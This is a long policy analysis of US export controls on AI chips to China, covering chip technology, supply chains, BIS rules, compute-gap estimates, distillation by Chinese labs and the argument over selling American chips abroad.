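# Whether US-led controls on AI chips can hold until China or others make their own

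## AI chips, the machines that make them, and the US export rules

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines used to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. Japan and the Netherlands, whose firms supply some of the key machines, agreed to bring their own rules closer to the American ones, though differences remain.

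The US government gave military reasons for the controls. BIS said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists more specific goals. Washington wanted to impair Chinese work on AI and supercomputing by cutting off the best chips. It also wanted to withhold the design tools and machines that China would need to make such chips itself, and the western components it would need to build the machines. A ban on chips alone would work only until Chinese factories caught up. The restrictions on tools and components are meant to delay that, and much of the dispute over the controls is about when it will happen.

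### What an AI chip does

A computer stores an AI model as a very long list of numbers called parameters. Running the model means multiplying large tables of these numbers by tables that represent the input. Nearly all of that work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, over and over. Most of these steps do not depend on one another, so they can be done at the same time. An AI chip, or accelerator, has thousands of small arithmetic units to do this, while an ordinary processor has perhaps a few dozen more versatile ones. AI chips are usually compared with the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. It has special circuits, called Tensor Cores, that multiply and add whole blocks of numbers at once.

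Training a model takes the most arithmetic. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts its parameters a little after each batch. In January 2025 BIS set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), above which certain finished models would themselves be subject to export controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (those stored as eight binary digits). At that pace a single chip would need about 1,600 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips would need about two months, and longer in practice, since no training run keeps every chip at peak speed.

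Running a finished model also takes many chips, because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so holding one copy takes thirteen chips, and a popular service runs many copies. The chips holding a copy constantly pass results to each other, so the speed of the links between them matters, as does the speed at which memory can feed each chip.

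AI chips differ so much in computing power, or compute, that counting them is misleading. Analysts instead measure total compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same amount. Some estimates use B300-equivalents, based on a more powerful Nvidia chip, and have to be converted before they can be compared with H100e figures.

### The supply chain and who can block it

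| Step | Main firms outside China | Chinese firm | Governments that can block China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD (US) | Huawei | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, and the United States through its tools and software |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT | South Korea, United States |
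| Chipmaking machines | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), Applied Materials and others (US) | AMEC | Netherlands, Japan, United States |

Companies such as Nvidia design chips and leave the manufacturing to others. They use specialised software, mostly from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. In May 2025, BIS told the software firms that they needed licences to sell in China. It lifted the requirement in July, after Beijing agreed to resume licensing sales of rare earth magnets to American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. China can therefore use export controls as leverage too, and it has also restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. US restrictions at the design stage have become much less effective, because Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, designs its own line of AI chips, the Ascend series.

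A foundry then makes the chip from the design. TSMC makes the H100, which has 80 billion transistors, according to PNY's datasheet *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Foundries name their production processes in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area and less electricity for each operation. SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, makes chips for Huawei. Blocking a company from using a foundry depends on the foundry knowing who its customers are. According to CSIS, Huawei also used shell companies to order about 2 million chiplets, which are partial chips for later assembly, from TSMC before TSMC discovered the deception and stopped.

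The arithmetic units sit idle unless data reaches them fast enough, so manufacturers mount stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), right beside the processor. BIS put HBM under a China-wide control in December 2024, and some experts regard it as the main chokepoint for Huawei's Ascend chips. China, led by CXMT, went from almost none of the world memory chip market to about 5 percent in five years, but that figure covers all memory, and HBM is among the hardest kinds to make. Packaging, the last stage, joins processor and memory into one unit. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, points out that different generations of Nvidia chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity. Chinese producers face a similar constraint, because the scarcest step limits how many chips they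 can finish.

Chip factories depend on lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon with light. ASML, the leading supplier, has never sold China its newest generation, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) and prints the finest patterns. The older generation uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and prints coarser patterns. A factory can get finer ones from it by exposing the same layer several times, but this adds steps and produces more defective chips. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that China owns several hundred DUV machines and judges them almost certainly capable of printing millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials and others supply the equipment for the many steps between exposures, such as depositing and etching each layer.

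CSIS argues that chipmaking machines are better suited to export controls than chips are. Manufacturers build these machines in small numbers, and the machines are heavy and hard to transport, install and maintain. Chips are easy to hide and are produced by the million.

### How a control works in law

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it change the rules without advance notice or public comment. It can therefore tighten or loosen them very quickly.

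The US controls AI chip exports mainly through licence requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, which covers AI chips under entry 3A090, and sets out which destinations require a licence for each entry. Shipping a controlled chip without a required licence is illegal, and an exporter's chance of getting one depends on BIS's review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS starts from a refusal that the applicant has to overcome. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its merits. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China, on certain conditions, and BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result. These chips still require a licence, but a change in review policy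 can greatly alter the effect of that requirement.

The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them controlled goods. Huawei and SMIC are on the list. Companies can escape its restrictions by reorganising. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, BIS did not list Honor under its new owner, and Honor resumed working with American suppliers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), BIS extended the restrictions in September 2025 to any firm at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended the change. The same law firm counted no additions to the list in the first half of 2026.

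Under the foreign direct product rule, a product that a foreign company makes outside the United States still needs a US licence if specified American technology, software or equipment was used to make it. For example, if a Chinese firm designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs permission from BIS to deliver it because its production lines depend on American tools, even though nothing crosses an American border. BIS applied the rule to Huawei's suppliers in 2020 and to advanced computing in October 2022, then extended it to chipmaking machines in December 2024, with exemptions for countries that align their own policies. Congress may now use the rule to threaten allies. The proposed MATCH Act would give countries such as Japan and the Netherlands 150 days to show progress on tightening their restrictions before Washington applied the rule, according to a policy brief from the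 Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026).

Each of these instruments was designed for goods that move from one party to another, so they fitted remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre in another country, badly. BIS had long advised that a company providing computing capacity ships nothing to its customer and so falls outside the regulations, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. In November 2026 BIS departed from that advice for large amounts of AI computing power, using its own unit to define "large".

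### Total processing performance

That unit is total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so in practice 2 × MacTOPS is the operations-per-second figure on the chip's datasheet.

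Datasheets need some care, though. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. The figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips zeros when a model has them in a regular pattern, and an earlier datasheet from Nvidia (2024) notes that speeds are half as high without it. The figure for ordinary arithmetic is therefore 1,979 trillion, and

TPP of an H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

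The H100 runs at half the speed on 16-bit numbers, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives the same result. This keeps a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter numbers.

Entry 3A090 puts data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more in its strictest category. An H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 also fall into this category if their "performance density", meaning TPP relative to the chip's area, is high enough. Without this second test, a manufacturer could avoid the strictest category by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones and selling them together.

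The November 2026 rule applies TPP to whole data centres. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence for chips if it knows that the data centre receiving them gives, or will give, companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 758 chips. The Vanguard USA (2026) relays a similar count of about 750. Using the figure with the asterisk instead would give 379. A cluster of 758 H100s, running at peak without a break, would take a little over two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is well below what a leading developer would want for a training run of that size.

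TPP doesn't measure memory or the links between chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with fewer processing cores but fast memory, a combination that suits running models better than training them. Totals in H100-equivalents have the same weakness when analysts calculate them from processing power alone.

### October 2022 to December 2026

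The main dates up to 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service and AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025). Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* covers later events, into November 2026.

- **October 2022:** BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips that fell below the new limits.
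- **October 2023:** BIS rewrote the limits around TPP and caught those chips too. It also extended the restrictions to countries in the Middle East and to the overseas operations of Chinese companies.
- **December 2024:** BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and put 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations on the Entity List.
- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
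- **April and May 2025:** The Trump administration required licences for Nvidia's H20, then announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **July and August 2025:** Washington reversed course on the H20 and approved sales in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. Beijing reportedly told Chinese firms not to buy it.
- **December 2025 and January 2026:** President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS changed its review policy to match.
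- **April 2026:** Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes as an attempt to close loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment.
- **November 2026:** The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. It also added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, the United Arab Emirates.
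- **December 2026:** On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was necessary agreed to attach the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act (on chip sales) and the Chip Security Act (on tracking chips abroad) to the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported the agreement; Congress had still to pass the bill.

### What it would mean for the controls to hold

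Whether the controls can hold depends on three conditions, any of which can fail while the others stand.

For the controls to matter, China must still be unable to make enough comparable chips. According to CSIS, export controls matter only while the United States and its allies have technology that China wants and needs. Huawei and SMIC already make AI chips, but a country can make some good ones and still fall far short of what its AI companies want to buy.

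For the controls to hold, other governments must keep applying them. The allies that make chipmaking machines, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, decide which ones their firms may sell to Chinese factories, unless Washington overrides them. Countries such as Malaysia and Singapore buy US-designed chips or host data centres that use them, and much of the checking on where those chips go and who rents them has to happen there.

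The controls also depend on Washington keeping its policy steady. In April 2025 the administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but by August it was approving them in return for a share of the revenue. Chips that China buys under licence narrow the gap as surely as smuggled ones.

The gap in compute between the United States and China is a better test of the controls than whether any chips leak, because some chips will reach China and some Chinese factories will improve under any policy. While Washington was still considering H200 exports, IFP estimated that unrestricted sales would shrink the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times China's compute, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopted 4-bit arithmetic. China would have many American chips anywhere in that range, but it would have nearly caught up only at the lower end.

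## The case that a lead of a few years is worth holding

Few supporters of the controls claim that China will never make good AI chips. They argue that it will take China long enough, and their reasoning has four steps:

1. More compute produces more capable AI models.
2. The United States and its allies control most of the world's compute, and the machines that make more of it.
3. AI will do most to decide who holds economic and military power within the next few years.
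4. A lead through those years is therefore enough, and the controls need not last for ever.

### Who makes the argument

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), Chris McGuire argues that the American lead in AI rests on compute alone, because China matches or beats the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. The compute used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. Even on generous assumptions, Huawei would produce about 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027. McGuire sets no date for decisive AI, but expects China's shortage to get worse because its demand for compute is growing faster than its output.

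*Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, places the crucial period in 2027 and 2028, when the group expects AI systems to start speeding up AI research. The group estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, and it expected those shares to stay roughly constant through 2027. The group worries most that humans will lose control of AI, and it would prefer an agreement between the two countries. Without one, it ranks enforcing the chip controls above every other American policy for competing with China.

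Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also expects a decision soon. Its paper *2028* (2026) predicts that transformative AI, which it likens to a "country of geniuses in a data center", will arrive by 2028. It argues that if Washington closes the loopholes in the controls and stops Chinese labs from copying American models, the United States may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an August 2026 IFP paper by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes extending the US lead to gain time for managing the risks of automated AI research and to strengthen the US position in international negotiations. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, whose brief on the MATCH Act deals with chipmaking machines, also supports keeping the lead.

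Anthropic has a commercial interest in preserving the American lead. Chinese labs sell cheaper rivals to its products, and in its paper the company asks Congress to make unauthorised copying of American models clearly illegal. American AI companies also compete with Chinese ones for scarce chips. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, points out that chips not sold to China go to other buyers, usually American ones. The other organisations sell neither chips nor models. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it would like to sell more chips to China.

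### What a lead would buy

A temporary lead is worth little if the other side catches up a year later. Supporters therefore need a reason why being first has lasting effects.

The most ambitious reason to hold a lead is that AI progress can speed up further AI progress. Researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute. Once AI systems do much of the research, the country with more chips can run more of these systems and test more of their ideas, so Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to compound. If that is right, a one-year lead at the start of the process could become much larger by the end.

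A more modest argument is that a lead gives defenders time to prepare for each dangerous capability as it appears. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to get into American infrastructure. Even a six-month lead gives defenders that long to patch. They benefit whether or not there is a single decisive moment, but only while the lead lasts.

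Supporters also argue that a lead would give the US time to develop AI more slowly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. In a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly. But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, for *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's answer is "as large as possible". Without a target size for the lead, Washington has no point at which it could relax the controls, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are temporary.

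Anthropic's paper has a similar difficulty. It warns against calling the competition a race, because there is no finish line at which one side wins, but it also treats 2028 as the year by which the United States must have secured its position. These claims are consistent only if an early advantage tends to last, because research gains compound or because customers and allies adopt American systems and stay with them.

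### How to measure a gap in months

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models draw on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compiled by the research group Epoch AI. It combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as mathematics and programming. A plain average would mislead, because developers do not run every model on every test and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch instead fits a statistical model in which

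expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(*a*_b × (*C*_m − *D*_b))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Epoch estimates these quantities together, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, provided that other models' scores link those benchmarks.

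In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 152 on the index. DeepSeek-V3.2, which a Chinese lab had released ten days earlier, scored about 145. That gap of about 7 points is similar to the width of each score's uncertainty range, which was 149 to 157 for GPT-5.2 and 141 to 147 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Analysts usually convert a gap in scores into months by finding when the best American model first reached the Chinese model's present score. The blogger scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's best American score, and estimating it requires a forecast of Chinese compute and talent. Using the backward-looking method, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

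Release dates understate the American lead because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, warned in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the real gap may be widening for this reason. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, would add about two months to the American lead to account for the delay.

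The best score on the index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before, according to Epoch AI, so a lead of seven months now represents far more progress than it did in 2023. But SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a Washington think tank, estimates from Epoch's chart that the gap in points fell from about 26 in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and then rose to 9 in November 2025. A later comparison puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 158.

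Published estimates of the US lead for 2026 differ. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article from April, put it at two to three months. In October, Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gave three to six months, and in November the writer Dan Wang gave six to nine in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. All three put the United States ahead, but by much less than the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

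### From a compute ratio to a lead in months

According to ChinaTalk, an October 2026 analysis by IFP found that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the measured lead is about 6.5 months. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

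A rough calculation shows where a figure like 13 months can come from. If one side has *R* times as much compute as the other, and the effective compute of both grows by a factor *g* each year, then the weaker side reaches the stronger side's present level after

lag in months = 12 × ln(*R*) / ln(*g*)

McGuire's growth rate of 4.2 covers only hardware and spending. Suppose developers also learn each year to get the same result from a third of the compute, and both countries learn it at the same time. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 4.2 × 3 = 12.6 a year, and a ratio of 16 gives a lag of 13 months. If Chinese labs were as late with new methods as they are with compute, only the growth of 4.2 would count, and the lag would be 23 months.

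| US advantage in compute | What the ratio compares | Lag if methods spread at once | Lag if methods arrive as late as compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | All advanced AI chips in each country, 2024 (AI Futures Project) | 8 months | 13 months |
| 7 times | National compute, November 2026 (Freedom Frequency) | 9 months | 16 months |
| 11 times | National compute if Washington tightens the controls (Anthropic, citing another study) | 11 months | 20 months |
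| 16 times | Leading labs in each country, 2026 (IFP, as reported by ChinaTalk) | 13 months | 23 months |

Because the relation is logarithmic, each doubling of the American advantage adds only a little over three months to the lag when methods spread freely. Tighter controls therefore bring diminishing returns, while a large relaxation can shorten the lag substantially. IFP earlier estimated that unrestricted chip sales would cut the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, which corresponds to a lag of roughly one to nine months.

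Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but the range is close to the 13 and 23 months in the last row. The lower end would require the United States to keep its present advantage in compute and stop distillation almost completely. The upper end would also require it either to keep its research methods secret or to raise its compute advantage to about 160-fold. The controls are unlikely to raise it that far. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Removing all of them would triple a 16-fold advantage to 48-fold, which still gives a lag of only 18 months.

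Secrecy would also be hard. The AI Futures Project notes that AI companies constantly pick up one another's methods from published papers, the models themselves and researchers who change jobs. A government could isolate its researchers on a secure base, but many would quit.

The compute that one developer can use for a single model matters more than a country's total. For this reason, the AI Futures Project forecast that China would lag by only three to six months through 2028, despite a fivefold American advantage in total compute. It assumed that Beijing would start pooling compute in 2026 until one national project held 10 percent of the world's supply, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company. In April 2026, The Cipher Brief still described a Chinese industry of competing firms. If Beijing merged their efforts, it could shorten the lag without acquiring more chips.

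### Can talent make up for chips?

According to the AI Futures Project, DeepSeek bought many of its chips before the controls took hold, and later analysis put its real costs nearer 1.6 billion dollars than 6 million. Many commentators had concluded that clever engineering had made the controls irrelevant, because in January 2025 DeepSeek appeared to have matched the best American models with a training budget of 6 million dollars.

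The group also modelled how much extra talent could achieve with a fixed amount of compute. In the model, using AI systems to multiply the number of top researchers by a thousand sped up progress only 25 times, because the researchers had to wait for chips to test their ideas. On that model, a Chinese advantage in talent of two to four times would make little difference. The result depends on the group's assumptions about how research works, and nobody has observed a laboratory with that many AI researchers.

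Chinese developers themselves complain about a lack of compute. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called it the company's biggest constraint. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* relayed a Reuters report that Zhipu AI had postponed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. Companies that want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but a postponed release is better evidence than a complaint because it loses them customers.

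### Distillation

After training a large language model on text, developers improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever worked. American companies now use more than half of their compute for such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times. A lab can skip much of that trial and error through distillation, which involves sending a stronger model many questions, recording its answers and any visible reasoning, and training the lab's own model to imitate them.

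Developers use the technique legitimately on their own models. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. The dispute is about labs that use false accounts to collect outputs from a competitor's model. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba collected over 151 million of them.

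IFP estimated, partly by calibrating against DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation cuts the 13-month lag roughly in half, to about 6.5 months. In the formula above, halving the lag has the same effect as taking the square root of the compute ratio, so if that is right, a 16-fold advantage shrinks to fourfold. This is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

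However, the evidence for the estimate is thin. A small model learning from a much stronger one has more to gain than a model already close to the frontier. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate what Chinese labs copied from what they developed, and Brookings judges that distillation does not fully explain their progress. ChinaTalk suspects that following close behind is worth more than 6.5 months, because followers also buy older training data at a fraction of the price and adopt methods others have already paid to test. Saif Khan told the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he also writes with Fist for IFP, so the two estimates may not be independent.

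A better test of how much distillation matters may be under way, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs that others are harvesting their outputs. Anthropic says its measures have so far cut the data lost to distillers by 90 to 99 percent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Programming remains exposed because a model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer has to reveal those actions, and a Chinese lab can check copied code by running it. If distillation is worth half the gap, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. Tom's Hardware already mentions an estimate that puts the gap at nine months. But the new American rule on remote access took effect only weeks after the labs tightened their defences, so it will be hard to tell which caused any widening.

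Copying also doesn't supply the chips needed to run a finished model. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim, a compute policy specialist at the RAND research institute, predicted in 2025 that Chinese models would equal American ones within the year. Heim still expected the United States to keep its advantage, because it could run far more copies for far more users. Chinese models did not catch up on Epoch's index that year. Even if they do, Heim's argument matters for the controls, because a chip shortage limits how widely China can use AI as well as how good its best model is.

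### If the decisive years come later

The most serious objection is that AI may take a decade or more to become decisive, which would give China time to build its own supply of chips first. The lead would then have run out before it mattered, American companies would have lost a large market, and the controls would have pushed China to develop a competing industry. A version of this last complaint, in American Affairs, is that without the controls, Chinese chip factories would have remained reluctant to use inferior Chinese machines.

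The AI Futures Project largely accepts the point about time. It says that China "will be in a strong position" if AI does not accelerate rapidly until the 2030s, when China will have more chips of its own and plenty of electricity. But it argues that stricter enforcement can delay China's independence in chips. It expected China to make significant numbers of chips in the early 2030s under weak enforcement, but not to become independent until the late 2030s under strict enforcement that also covered components and equipment. On those dates, even loose controls would last long enough if AI becomes decisive in 2028, but only strict controls would if that happens in 2035.

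IFP answers the complaint about costs differently, arguing that Beijing will reserve part of the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers whatever Washington allows, so selling American chips would do little to hold them back. If so, the controls give up less than critics suppose and could be worthwhile even to someone who doubts that AI will be decisive soon. That person would have to weigh the chance that AI is decisive early, multiplied by the value of being ahead, against lost sales and a stronger Chinese industry if it is decisive late. Someone who gives 2028 a one-in-four chance could still favour the controls if the stakes are as high as Anthropic believes.

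Opinion on the date remains divided. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer write that recent evidence points to shorter timelines than people had thought. They ask whether American companies could deliberately slow AI development without being overtaken, and argue that the important question is then what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down, not how many months behind Chinese models are now. Fist and colleagues are more cautious. They find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, with capabilities in software development doubling about every seven months, but think it less clear how much automation would speed up AI as a whole.

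The Cipher Brief argues that no date will be decisive, because AI improves continuously and no threshold confers a lasting advantage. It expects the country that spreads AI through its economy fastest to gain most. China is strong in this area, with cheap models, more than half of the world's industrial robot installations and rapid growth in electricity supply. Heim's point about chips partly answers this argument, because spreading AI through an economy also takes compute. But this competition would last for decades, and controls meant to win it would have to outlast China's effort to build its own chip industry.

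## The case for making American chips the world's standard

If the country that spreads AI most widely gains most from it, the United States may do better to sell its chips than to withhold them. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it for 33 years, has been the best-known advocate of this view. He argues that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia chips produce models that run best on those chips, so American technology spreads wherever people adopt the models. He also argues that developers cut off from Nvidia chips will build a rival system that competes with Nvidia everywhere.

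Supporters disagree about how much to sell. Huang wanted to compete in China while giving American customers the newest chips first. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, said the leading American chip should not go to China (Tom's Hardware, *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*). He worried more that strict rules would drive other countries to Huawei, though WDEZ reported that he also presided over looser rules on chip shipments to China. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, would restrict chipmaking machines and keep advanced chips out of Chinese military systems. But its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) opposed the ban on weaker chips such as the H20. Kumar, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, goes furthest and would abandon the chip controls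 (*China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, 2025).

Nvidia would profit directly from the policy Huang recommended, and the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* treats him as a chief executive arguing for his own business. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and readers can check each step.

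### How lock-in works

An AI chip needs short programs, called kernels, to divide the work among its arithmetic units. Writing fast kernels takes close knowledge of the chip. Nvidia supplies kernels and programming tools under the name CUDA.

In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang described how CUDA's popularity reinforces itself. Developers want their programs to run on as many machines as possible. Several hundred million Nvidia processors are in use, and every large cloud company has them, so developers write for CUDA first. Their work improves the software available for Nvidia chips. Better software attracts more buyers, which gives other developers more reason to choose CUDA.

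Developers also design models to fit particular chips. Many recent models contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Designers can choose the size and number of experts to suit a chip's memory and links. The founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis says in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that DeepSeek designed its experts for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and that the resulting models run poorly on Google's own AI chips.

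Anyone who moves such a model to another make of chip has to rewrite kernels and accept lower speed until engineers have tuned the new ones. Huang said that when Nvidia's engineers work on a customer's software, the model often runs 1.5 to 3 times as fast. A customer who leaves Nvidia has to find that expertise elsewhere.

Chip sales pay for research on the next generation of chips. ITIF argues that the American market alone is too small to support this research, so a company that loses foreign customers will eventually fall behind.

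Huang feared that the same process would work for Huawei. By his count, half of the world's AI developers are in China, and Chinese firms contribute the most to open models, which people can download and run on their own machines. If those developers moved to Huawei, its software would improve, open models would run best on its chips, and buyers in India, Africa and the Middle East would have a reason to choose Huawei's chips. Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek launched a model on Huawei chips first.

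Patel objected that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China without locking anyone in, and that Chinese carmakers and phone makers now dominate. Huang answered that people can change their brand of car in a day, but switching computing platforms takes a lot of time and money.

How much that matters depends on the size of the buyer. Rewriting software costs about the same for a company with a thousand chips as for one with a million, but the savings grow with the number of chips. Switching pays when

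spending on chips × fraction saved > cost of rewriting the software

Suppose that rewriting software for a rival's chips costs $100 million and that those chips do the same work for 20 percent less. A company that spends $10 billion on chips would save $2 billion and should switch, but a start-up that spends $50 million would save only $10 million and should not. Lock-in is therefore weakest among the largest buyers, and five of them provide about 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Patel noted that Anthropic already runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Huang called Anthropic a unique case, but Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are also large enough to pay for a switch.

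### Selling one generation behind

The Trump administration compromised by keeping the newest chips from China and selling it older or weaker ones. In July 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip, Quartz reported. *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025) recorded the aim of staying one step ahead of what China could build while selling it enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". If this works, Chinese developers stay on CUDA, Huawei loses orders, and American labs still have better chips than their Chinese competitors.

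However, a chip one step behind America's best is much more powerful than a chip one step ahead of China's best, and the gap is growing. When President Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, the H200 was the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation. A Council on Foreign Relations briefing rated it six times better than the best chip then available to China. Nvidia has since begun shipping its Vera Rubin generation, so Blackwell is now one generation behind. Epoch AI puts Blackwell's B300 at 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, against 2 quadrillion for Huawei's Ascend 950. A chip only one step ahead of Huawei's would be weaker than the H200, which has about twice the Ascend 950's total processing performance.

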